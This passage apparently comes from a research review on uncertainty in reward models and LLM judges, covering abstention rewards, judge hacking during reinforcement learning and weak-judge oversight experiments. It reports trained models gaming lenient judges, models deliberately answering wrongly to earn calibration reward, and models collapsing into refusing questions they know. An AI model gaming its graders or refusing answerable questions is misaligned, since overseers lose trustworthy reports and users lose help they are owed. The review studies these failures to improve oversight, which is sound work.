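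The ensemble may have done better than this suggests. Its uncertainty was the standard deviation of its members' raw scores, so arbitrary differences in their zero points could have hidden a rise in uncertainty. PURM's uncertainty for a dataset was the average overlap among the score distributions of its responses. That overlap would rise if the model gave all the Japanese answers similar scores, which suggests that the model can't tell them apart but is weaker evidence that it is uncertain about any single answer. An unfamiliar response with an extreme score would overlap with almost nothing and count as certain, even though optimizing against a reward model favors extreme scores.

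PURM's uncertainty also reflects disagreement among the training labels. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels, the uncertainty rose until about half were reversed, then fell as the opposite preference became consistent. A high value can therefore mean either ignorance or disagreement, which Lail tried to separate for LLM judges. The estimate was still useful as a penalty in training. With it, the best win rate against GPT-4o was 54.7%, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary reward model.

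*RewardUQ* covers more architectures but doesn't test whether their uncertainty estimates rise on unfamiliar data. It trained them on three preference datasets, starting from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and evaluated them on RewardBench. The Bayesian linear head came first in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. The two methods that leave the language model unchanged did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model.

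The ranking in *RewardUQ* is also a doubtful guide for abstention. It counts a prediction as confident if the two responses' ranges don't overlap. With T right and F wrong predictions, of which C_T and C_F are confident, the score is

C_T/(T + 0.2F) − C_F/(F + 0.2T).

Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident about 40 of the correct rankings and 5 of the wrong ones. Abstaining on the other 55 pairs would cut its error rate from 20% to 11%. This model scores 0.34, while a model with the same accuracy that is confident about every pair scores 0.40, even though it would never abstain.

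### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Disagreement within an ensemble gives some information about its errors. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset and measured the variance of their predictions on new prompts. A language model supplied the correct preferences, so accuracy here means agreement with that model rather than with people. The ensemble was right on 92.0% of pairs in the tenth with the least disagreement and 59.4% in the tenth with the most. Using the variance to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.67.

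That leaves many errors undetected. The ensemble was wrong on 24.3% of all pairs, so sending the most disputed tenth to a human would have caught only about a sixth of its errors. On fresh pairs written by an ordinary language model, it was wrong 34.3% of the time, but only 4.4% of pairs were both misjudged and in the most disputed tenth, so about seven in eight errors fell outside that tenth. Some of these errors were probably on near-ties, where mistakes matter less.

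Formenti and colleagues then trained two language models to play a game in which one wrote responses that the ensemble's models would agree on and the other wrote alternatives that they would disagree on. The share of pairs that were both wrong and above the same threshold rose to 9.6%, while the total share of errors fell to 19.4%. Searching for disagreement is therefore a good way to find pairs worth labelling, but it tends to miss errors that all five models share. An optimizer could exploit those errors without raising the uncertainty estimate.

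### Reward models for single steps

Some reward models score each step of a solution by estimating the chance that it will lead to a correct answer. To make the training labels, a solver completes the solution from that step several times, and the label is the share of attempts that succeed. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of such a score r into two parts:

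r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Here q₁ is the chance that the solver that made the labels succeeds from a given step, and q₂ is the same chance for the solver now in use. Suppose q₁ is 12/16, or 0.75, and q₂ is 4/16, or 0.25. A reward model that has learned its labels perfectly gives the step a score of 0.75, which is 0.5 too high for the solver now in use.

Both parts got worse outside the training data. With the original solver, errors centred on zero for a familiar set of mathematics problems but were substantially larger for geometry problems held out of training. With a weaker solver, the scores were too high even on familiar problems, and more so on unfamiliar ones.

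Qiao and colleagues use an ensemble and train a small network to predict which members to trust at each step. They shift weight towards the lower scores by multiplying each member's weight by e^(−r/β), where r is that member's score. If two equally trusted members give 0.9 and 0.5 and β = 0.2, the combined score is 0.55 instead of the simple average of 0.70. If both give 0.9, the score stays at 0.9, so the correction can't fix an overestimate that every member shares. Members trained on the same strong solver's labels will tend to share one.

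In *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald instead learn confidence bounds from the reward model's hidden states. They tested the method on ordinary mathematics problems and on harder ones from outside the training distribution. It substantially improved calibration for reward models that already ranked solutions reliably. This fits the general rule that recalibration can't create a good ranking.

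### Asking a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues chose to refer uncertain pairs. Their preference model reads both responses together and computes a preference strength g and an uncertainty u, which grows with the pair's distance from the training data. Dividing g by u moves the preference probability for unfamiliar pairs only slightly towards 50%. A strength of 3 gives 95% when u = 1 and 89% when u = 1.45. Only about 2% of benchmark pairs had a u above 1.45. The adjusted probability would therefore show little sign that a pair is unfamiliar, and the system uses u itself to decide which pairs to refer.

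After training on 6,766 pairs, this estimate was higher on average for unfamiliar data (RewardBench and RM-Bench) than for held-out pairs from the training source. The system sent pairs whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that can also declare a tie. The table gives the accuracy on RM-Bench when the system sent the most uncertain pairs and when it sent the same number at random.

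| Share referred | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Referring 44% of pairs raised accuracy by 13.9 points, whereas referring the same share at random would have raised it by 9.1. About a third of the gain therefore came from knowing which pairs were unfamiliar, and the rest came from using a better judge more often. On RewardBench's chat pairs, the combination was right on 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for the preference model alone and 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1 alone.

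The system refers pairs that are unfamiliar, but not those that are merely closely matched. Jung and colleagues' cascade of LLM judges didn't make this distinction.

### Rewarding abstention in other models

A reward model abstains when it withholds its own score. This is different from rewarding abstention, which means giving a score, often a high one, to another model's "I don't know". A reward model may be able to do either without being able to do the other.

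The simplest rewards for abstention are fixed rules. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a model gained 2 points for a right answer to a four-option question and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess lost 1.75 points on average. The trained model guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, but abstained on them when there was no penalty for doing so.

*TIAR* (2026) starts with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which put Chow's threshold at 50%. It then changes the reward for abstaining to 1 − 2p, where p is the model's success rate when it attempts the question. At p = 0.25, abstaining earns 0.5, while an attempt loses 0.5 on average. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. These rules require someone to know the right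 answers or which questions are unanswerable.

Without such labels, a reward model has to judge whether a refusal was justified, and many do this badly. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tests models on ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark in which each question comes with retrieved documents. Some pairs contain an answer and a refusal, and the reward model should prefer the answer if the documents contain it and the refusal if they don't.

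| Model | Preferred the answer when the evidence was sufficient | Preferred the refusal when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 93.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.6% | 28.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 74.4% | 30.0% |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 70.0% | 2.0% |
| Ministral 8B after training | 93.0% | 78.0% |

Most of the untrained models chose the justified refusal in only 28% to 36% of pairs. Llama preferred an attempt in 88.6% of the pairs where the documents supported one and in 72% of those where they didn't, so it mostly favoured answering. SFR-Judge was near chance on both kinds of pair. Skywork-Reward, a purpose-built reward model, almost never preferred a justified refusal. Each percentage comes from only about 50 pairs, so small differences mean little.

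The study tested general language models (Gemma, Llama and Ministral) and scored each response by the probability that the model gave to its text, so the results may not apply to reward models trained on preferences. Preference training also does not always favour answering over abstaining, since the Tülu 3 checkpoints that Kirichenko and colleagues tested mostly got better at abstaining during that stage.

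Training changes the bias. The last row of the table shows Ministral after Franzone and colleagues trained it on general and legal comparisons. For the legal ones, they took 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, and removed the supporting passage from half of the document sets. Four language models wrote the responses, and another labelled them.

Justified refusals averaged 12 tokens and unsupported answers averaged 104, so a model could judge by length instead of evidence. Adding the original legal pairs to the general ones didn't help. After the researchers rewrote the responses to similar lengths, training raised Ministral's accuracy on the legal test from 59.3% to 84.9%. They rewrote the test pairs in the same way, so some of this gain may come from recognizing the style of the rewrites.

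The training also helped with unfamiliar law. Before training, Ministral answered "yes" to almost every yes/no question about US housing statutes. Its average accuracy across questions whose answer was "yes" and those whose answer was "no" rose from 50.2% to 67.4% after training. On US bar exam questions, which require more legal reasoning, its accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 60.7%, too small a change to be sure of with 117 questions.

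## Training experiments in which a judge supplies the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, a grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A grading mistake that would distort one score in an evaluation can therefore reinforce behaviour that persists after training. When no answer key exists, the grader is often an LLM judge.

### Grading that rewards guessing

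Most benchmarks reward guessing because they give no points for abstaining and deduct none for errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* surveys ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score conversations against a rubric, and this scoring may rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

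Language models start guessing before any grading, because a base model learns to imitate text and some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but grading that gives no credit for abstaining teaches it to guess.

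The paper proposes changing the main benchmarks. Adding more hallucination tests would not be enough, because a model that admitted ignorance would still score worse on all the other benchmarks than one that guessed. Each question would state a confidence target *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for errors, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. Testers could then check whether a model answers fewer questions, and makes fewer errors, as the target rises. If the target were hidden, no model could score best at every target unless it was always right.

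Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning made models abstain less. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found more mixed effects in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on worked solutions and then rewarded it for correct answers in mathematics, which raised its mathematics accuracy from 46.6% to 67.2%. When the prompt told the model to abstain where appropriate, the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 59.5% to 49.9%. Without that instruction, the share rose from 38.7% to 45.2%. Adding an earlier stage, in which a stronger model judged pairs of reasoning samples and the Qwen3 model learned to imitate those comparisons, improved both accuracy and abstention. The stronger model's judgments were not used as a reward.

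### A judge that accepts too much

A judge can reward guessing even when wrong answers are supposed to earn nothing, because it marks some wrong answers as right. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was a judge's estimate that the answer was right, made without a reference answer. The experiments covered 12 pairings of model and judge.

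In all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance rates, the judges accepted more and more of the models' answers to held-out problems. Accuracy on those problems never rose by more than four percentage points on average, and it fell under the weaker judges. With one 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

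To check whether the judges had caused the lack of improvement, Wang also trained both models with rewards based on the true answers. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards were the reason it had not improved before. The smaller model didn't detectably improve even with the true answers, so its failure to improve under a judge can't be clearly attributed to the judge.

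Researchers disagree about whether this failure depends more on the gap in ability between the judge and the trained model or on the judge's own quality. Wang's results lean towards the judge's quality. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training accepted fewer additional wrong answers by the end of it (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the gap was weaker and could have been zero. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the pairing with the larger gap also went wrong sooner, which would not be expected if the gap mattered most.

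But 12 pairings that share models and judges are too few to separate the two explanations, especially because the measure of the gap depends partly on the judge's quality. Under either explanation, a rising approval rate during training is not evidence that the model's work is improving. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they trained, so the study provides little evidence about how well a judge can supervise a stronger system.

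### A judge that rejects too much

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used 814 training runs to examine what a model learns from its judge. A stricter threshold is the obvious remedy for a lenient judge, and the study included runs with a strict one.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when acceptance was more likely than not. Training used GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to each question from the model and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A KL penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour kept the changes small. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

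The graders included the answer key, the much stronger model Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five open judges of roughly the trained models' size. The open judges saw no reference answer and estimated the probability that each answer was right. With a threshold of 50%, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and the models trained on its rewards learned to answer almost every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold in steps.

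The table shows Llama's results on PopQA questions about well-known subjects. True reward is the training reward recalculated with the correct answers, on a scale of 0 to 100. The untrained model scored 80.7.

| Grader | True reward on new questions | New questions declined | Known capitals of former states declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 83.7 | 10% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 7% | 0% |
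| Qwen judge, 50% threshold | 81.7 | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting as many answers as the key | 81.0 | 26% | 42% |
| Qwen judge, accepting about half | 74.3 | 48% | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepting about 35% | 69.0 | 61% | 98% |

The last column comes from a separate test on the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. None of these questions appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the strictest version of the judge, it declined to answer 98% of the questions about those 187 former states, but only 1% of those about the present-day ones. For example, it had answered "Rome" for the Roman Empire all 32 times before training, but afterwards it answered "I don't know", while still naming the capital of Kazakhstan.

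Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked about the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but its threshold was about 98%. A judge this strict rejects many answers that it rates as very probably right, and small differences in its confidence determine which ones.

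### Changing twelve verdicts

Yue and Vance tested whether those few verdicts were the cause by replacing the judge with a fixed copy of its verdicts and changing only the ones on the 12 correct answers. After training with a copy of a strict Mistral judge's verdicts, Llama declined 31% of the questions about former states' capitals when the copy rejected none of the 12 correct answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them.

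The effect was even larger with a lenient grader, a copy of the Qwen judge that accepted as many answers as the answer key. Changing the 12 verdicts from accepted to rejected raised the refusal rate on these capitals from 5% to 90%. The rate was at most 13% in every run with the 12 accepted and at least 79% in every run with them rejected. In both versions, the models declined only 6% to 8% of new questions overall.

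The trained models also distinguished between the two kinds of question more sharply than their judges did. A strict OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The models trained with that judge declined to answer 89% of the time on former states and 5% on present-day ones. They had learned something close to a rule, probably because a model can recognize the kind of question but can't see how the judge would rate a particular answer.

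After training, Llama could still name most of the capitals it had declined to give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the models trained by the strictest Qwen judge answered correctly for 94% of those capitals. All six runs named Rome. For the Ottoman Empire, two runs named Constantinople and four named Edirne, an earlier capital.

### Why ordinary measurements missed it

A developer would normally monitor accuracy and the share of questions declined. To see whether these would reveal the problem, Yue and Vance also trained models with an answer key that rejected some right answers at random, and compared them with judge-trained models that abstained equally often. Per 100 new questions, the judge-trained models declined 25.5 that they could have answered, and the others about 26.6. The totals were similar because the judges' uncertainty had moved refusals from some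 kinds of question to others.

A careful developer could easily choose a damaging threshold, because its results can look like a clear improvement. At the threshold where the Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama gave 6 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 18 at the default threshold, and earned nearly the same true reward. But Llama had stopped giving 42% of the former states' capitals it knew (between 10% and 68% in individual runs).

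The losses extended beyond questions about capitals. Models trained by strict judges declined 83% of the "In what country is X?" questions that Llama had reliably answered correctly, compared with 42% for models trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for models trained with the answer key.

Breaking refusals down by kind of question would reveal such losses if the developer uses the right categories. The developer can also look for them before training, by having the judge grade the answers on which the model's own samples agree and counting how many it rejects for each kind of question. At the strictest threshold, these counts correlated fairly well with how often Llama later declined each of ten kinds of question (a rank correlation of 0.65). At the lenient threshold, the correlation was only 0.14, so a low count there would be weak evidence that training won't cause such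 losses.

Adding judges didn't help. A jury that accepted an answer when at least three of five judges did was better than its members at separating right answers from wrong ones. But when it accepted only 35% of answers, it rejected ten of Llama's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the models trained on its rewards declined to answer 95% of questions about those capitals. The judges tended to reject the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Voting can remove only the errors that judges don't share, and reward-model ensembles have the same weakness.

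Yue and Vance left the judge's threshold at 50% and instead raised the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85. This prevented the loss of the capitals, but the judge still rewarded wrong answers. Qwen gave about twice as many wrong answers as it did when trained with the answer key and the same reward for abstaining.

### A grader with no knowledge of its own

Even if a judge's doubts carry over to new questions, its knowledge may add little there. Yue and Vance found that the knowledge of all their graders corrected only about one additional answer in a hundred. They compared their trained models with untrained models that followed a simple rule. The rule was to sample 32 answers to each question and decline the questions with the least agreement, as many as the trained model declined. Across two models and three sets of questions, training with the answer key led to scores 0.8 points below this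 rule on average, and training with Sonnet led to scores 0.3 above it. Models trained with a judge that could see the reference answers scored 1.0 above it, but that advantage could be due to chance.

A reward can only select among answers that the model already gives. On a new question there is no grader, so the model has only its own confidence and what it has learned about different kinds of questions. Training mainly let the model make in one attempt a decision that had previously taken 32 samples.

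The researchers therefore tried a grader that used no answer key and no judge. If at least 20 of the untrained model's 32 samples agreed on an answer, training rewarded that answer. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know". On average, this method scored 0.2 points below training with the answer key, with a margin of error of about one point. Qwen lost 9% of the former states' capitals it had known, and Llama lost 11%.

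It fell clearly short in one case out of six, Qwen on TriviaQA, where it scored 3.4 points below the key. Qwen was overconfident there and often repeated the same wrong answer. Its answers were right at least half the time only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed, whereas 8 to 23 were enough in the other five cases. Answers with 20 to 25 matching samples were right only 47% of the time, so the reward was training the model to guess. Two runs that required 27 matching samples did as well as the key. But finding the right cutoff requires labelled questions, and even 100 gave only a rough estimate.

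The study covers short factual answers and uses a strong KL penalty. Without it, 22% to 94% of the answers to new questions changed. Yue and Vance also tried to test for a similar effect on open-ended requests, both harmless and harmful, but couldn't because the judges' mistaken rejections there weren't concentrated in particular categories.

### Collapse into blanket refusal

Even the answer key gave unreliable rewards on NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions, because matching its wording rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. These rejections were spread over all kinds of question, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the model saying "I don't know" to everything. Those four models had also lost knowledge, since they were right 4% of the time when forced to answer, compared with 26% before training.

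A model can collapse in this way even if the grading is perfect. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies the scoring behind the break-even rule, which gives +1 for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Suppose a model answers a question with probability s, the expected reward for answering is m, and v is the log-odds of answering. The reward pushes v in proportion to s(1 − s)m, and the KL penalty pulls v back towards its original value v₀ in proportion to s(1 − s)(v − v₀). Both contain the factor s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. So as the model gets closer to always abstaining, the KL penalty does less to pull it back, and the reward does less to make it answer questions it knows.

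The drift toward abstaining can begin only if answering every question loses points on average and the questions share the internal features that decide whether the model answers. Because these features are shared, losses on hard questions also discourage answers to easy ones. In tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions that met both conditions, the model's median probability of answering, measured across 500 questions it knew, fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run that ignored the rewards on the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

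The average reward rises during such a collapse because refusing scores zero and answering had been losing points, so a developer watching only the reward would think the model was improving. A larger model (7 billion parameters) also collapsed within ten steps and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps before it began answering most of the questions again, though that was a single run.

Che and colleagues also found that standard GRPO can change the effective penalty for a wrong answer. GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model abstains seven times out of eight and gives one wrong answer, with a penalty of 9. After the division, the wrong answer scores −2.65, the same as it would with a penalty of 1. A right answer in its place would score +2.65. The penalty of 9 was meant to make the model answer only when it was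 at least 90% sure, but once the model rarely answers, the effective threshold is 50%.

Some training methods that reward abstention do avoid collapse. *TIAR* beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 question sets, although its results come from a single training run. Che and colleagues point out that its penalty was already 1, so the division couldn't change the threshold, and that its training questions may not have made answering every question a losing strategy. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lowers the reward for refusing when a search agent's behaviour starts to collapse.

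The size of the reward for an unchecked answer also matters. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a verdict that nobody checks receives a reward of *b*, while an attempt receives *r* if it passes a check, which happens with probability *p*. Ignoring what happens on other cases, training favours the attempt when *pr* is greater than *b*. If the unchecked verdict is "I don't know", this is the break-even rule again.

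The same trade-off arises when the trained model is itself a judge. In one task, a model either approved a program, which earned *b* without a check, or called it faulty and had to supply an input on which it failed. If *b* is too high, the model learns to approve faulty programs. This didn't happen in any run where *pr* exceeded *b*. It also didn't happen in some runs where *pr* was slightly below *b*, because the model got better at passing the check before it stopped attempting it. But when *pr* was three times *b*, the two models tested on code approved only 45% and 52% of the correct programs. Raising the reward for finding faults too far can therefore make a judge reject correct programs.

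### Paying for honest confidence

Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer during training and report its confidence, with a threshold for abstaining applied only at deployment. Because the model cannot abstain during training, it cannot learn to do so too often. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score penalty, which is the squared error of the reported confidence.

Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, because a model can earn more reward by deliberately answering wrongly. If it has a 40% chance of being right and reports 40%, its expected squared error is 0.24. If it instead gives a wrong answer and reports 0%, its error is zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026, *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*) call this confidence reward hacking, and found that it can happen in training on ordinary datasets.

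They worked out which rewards prevent it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the model pays *k* times its squared error. With an honest report, a model whose chance of being right is *p* expects

p − kp(1 − p).

When *k* = 1, this equals p², so a better chance of being right always raises the expected reward. When *k* = 2 and *p* = 0.2, it is −0.12, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn more. The penalty therefore avoids favoring deliberately wrong answers only if *k* is at most 1.

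This reward is closely related to the penalties proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a model answers only when its stated confidence exceeds a target *t*, with the usual penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for errors. Adding up its scores over all possible targets, each weighted by 2(1 − *t*), gives exactly the reward with *k* = 1. Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from constant bonuses, every reward that meets their conditions comes from some weighting of this kind.

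In Che and colleagues' experiments, a combined reward worked much better than a reward for abstention. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%, while the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. But the confidence came from a probe on the model's hidden states, so the results don't show that the same training would work for confidence stated in words.

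### Setting the threshold after training

Training a model to abstain may not make it better at choosing when to abstain. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared methods at the same coverage, the share of questions answered. At equal coverage, a model can have a lower error rate because it gives better answers or because it declines more of the questions it would get wrong. Suppose a model would get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong before training. After training, it declines 300 questions, including 240 it would have got wrong, and corrects a net 30 of its other answers. It then makes 130 errors in 700 answers, a rate of 18.6%.

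They applied this accounting to TruthRL, which gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the original model had got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined wrong. When the original model used a threshold on semantic entropy to decide when to abstain, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

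Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly, then used a probe to select which answers to withhold. At matched coverage, their average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods that train models to abstain. Nearly all the advantage over TruthRL came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly better on average, so the simpler approach seems to match it.

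The simpler approach is also easier to adjust. A developer can move its threshold at any time, whereas changing TruthRL's reward for abstention from −0.5 to +0.5 and retraining moved coverage by less than five points in eight of the nine settings. But accuracy training often weakened Llama's own confidence signals. The probe weakened less because the researchers refitted it to each trained model, which requires answers that a person or another judge has already marked right or wrong.

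## Evidence on questions that no human can evaluate

The experiments on confidence, abstention and training needed some way to mark verdicts right or wrong, so that researchers could test whether a judge declines the cases it would get wrong. Nobody can mark verdicts this way on questions that no human can evaluate, so researchers use substitutes. They have weak judges assess stronger models, plant errors in correct proofs, search for contradictions, or record verdicts and check them once the answers are known.

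### Would people approve it, or is it right?

A judge trained on human verdicts learns to predict approval, which is a reasonable guide to whether an answer is good when people can evaluate it. But suppose 100 reviewers each have an hour to check a 300-page proof, and 95 approve it because they find no error in the pages they reach. A judge that predicts 95% approval is accurate, but neither its prediction nor the reviewers' approval shows whether the proof is valid. Lail's method for separating disagreement from ignorance wouldn't flag this case, because the reviewers hardly disagree and the judge can predict their verdicts.

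Experts can also approve work that contains errors. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its proof fills roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that formalization exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing hypotheses, but 34 deviations from the published record were serious enough to mention separately.

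The most substantial one concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes an issue in a published argument for the theorem and avoids it by proving the theorem a different way. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) notes that the old proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

If an LLM judge had been asked before October whether group theorists accepted that argument, it should have answered yes with high confidence. It should also have answered yes if asked whether the theorem was true, but no if asked whether the argument was valid. A judge calibrated on expert approval would have been confident that the argument was valid, and wrong.

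### A threshold that fails without warning

Suppose a judge rules on 1,000 labelled cases and accepts only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.90. It accepts 800, of which 40 are wrong, an error rate of 5%. The developer then gives it 1,000 harder cases that no human can evaluate. Its confidence scores have the same distribution as before, so it again accepts 800 verdicts. But 320 of these are wrong, an error rate of 40%.

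The developer sees the same coverage and average confidence as before. Checking a sample by hand wouldn't help, because people can check only the easier cases.

The guarantee on a confidence threshold covers only cases like the labelled ones used to set it. On a new source, the judge's output shows only how often it reports each confidence level, and those frequencies can stay the same while the error rate changes. KWIK learning doesn't assume that the source stays the same, but it requires the true answer each time the learner declines to answer. Badshah and colleagues' judges usually accepted fewer answers when a stronger model wrote them, but the researchers had labels for that model's answers.

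### Weak judges and stronger advisers

Researchers can imitate the problem by choosing questions that they can answer but the judge can't. In an early example, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people consulted an unreliable chatbot on difficult questions. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they had done unaided.

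*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the people with language models. It used nine tasks of 128 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the adviser, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. In three tasks, the adviser could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In the others, both had the same information, so a weaker judge's only disadvantage was its lower ability.

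In one arrangement, open consultancy, the adviser argued for whichever answer it believed. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the text questions without one and 71% of the questions with images. The judges found it about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. If a judge accepts right and wrong advice equally often, its approval adds no information about whether the advice is right, because the advice it accepts is wrong as often as the adviser is, here 12%, 16% and 29% of the time.

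In open debate, a second copy of the adviser argued for the other answer. The judges then noticed the adviser's wrong choices much more often, but sided with its right ones slightly less often. Debate didn't always beat having the judge answer alone. When judges couldn't see the article, debate helped most of them, but not the weakest, Gemma 7B. When judge and adviser had the same information, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro had no clear gain, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

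The judges had to choose one of the two answers, so the experiment measured how often they were misled but not whether they could have told when to abstain. All the questions also had answer keys, and the models are now old. Kenton and colleagues say it remains a key uncertainty whether humans could follow a superhuman system's arguments at all. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a successor by Engels and colleagues, which studies how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability between overseer and model.

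### From easier cases to harder ones

If confidence learned on easy cases stayed reliable on hard ones, a developer could set a confidence threshold using labeled cases and apply it to unlabeled ones. But Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on other tasks to forecast their own success were overconfident on mathematical word problems, which suggests that the reliability may not carry over.

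In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on competition mathematics and tested it on research mathematics. They wanted it to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. Their method, OSVerify, has two steps. A model first lists possible errors, checking the whole proof and then smaller parts of it. The model then examines each possible error 16 times to decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. They also trained the model for the second step on competition problems.

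The research problems came from First Proof, a set of ten lemmas that mathematicians took from their current work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions to be correct. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected within the 5% limit. The researchers chose fairly weak verifiers so that the problems would exceed what the models could reliably solve.

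| Method | Putnam competition problems | First Proof research problems |
|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify after training | 89.6% | 62.3% |

Training added 19 percentage points on the familiar kind of problem but only four on the research problems. The test also makes transfer look easier than it is, because the researchers picked each threshold using labelled proofs from the same test set. A developer with no labels for research proofs would have to use a threshold chosen on other data, and these figures don't show whether the 5% limit would hold.

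Even with the right threshold, the verifier's approval is weak evidence when valid proofs are rare. If a share p of proofs is valid, and the verifier rejects a share r of invalid proofs and f of valid ones, a human has to read

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r)/(p(1 − f))

approved proofs for each valid one found. With p = 5% and f = 5%, that is 13.8 proofs for voting and 8.5 for the trained verifier. This saves the human a good deal of reading, but about seven of every eight approvals would still be wrong.

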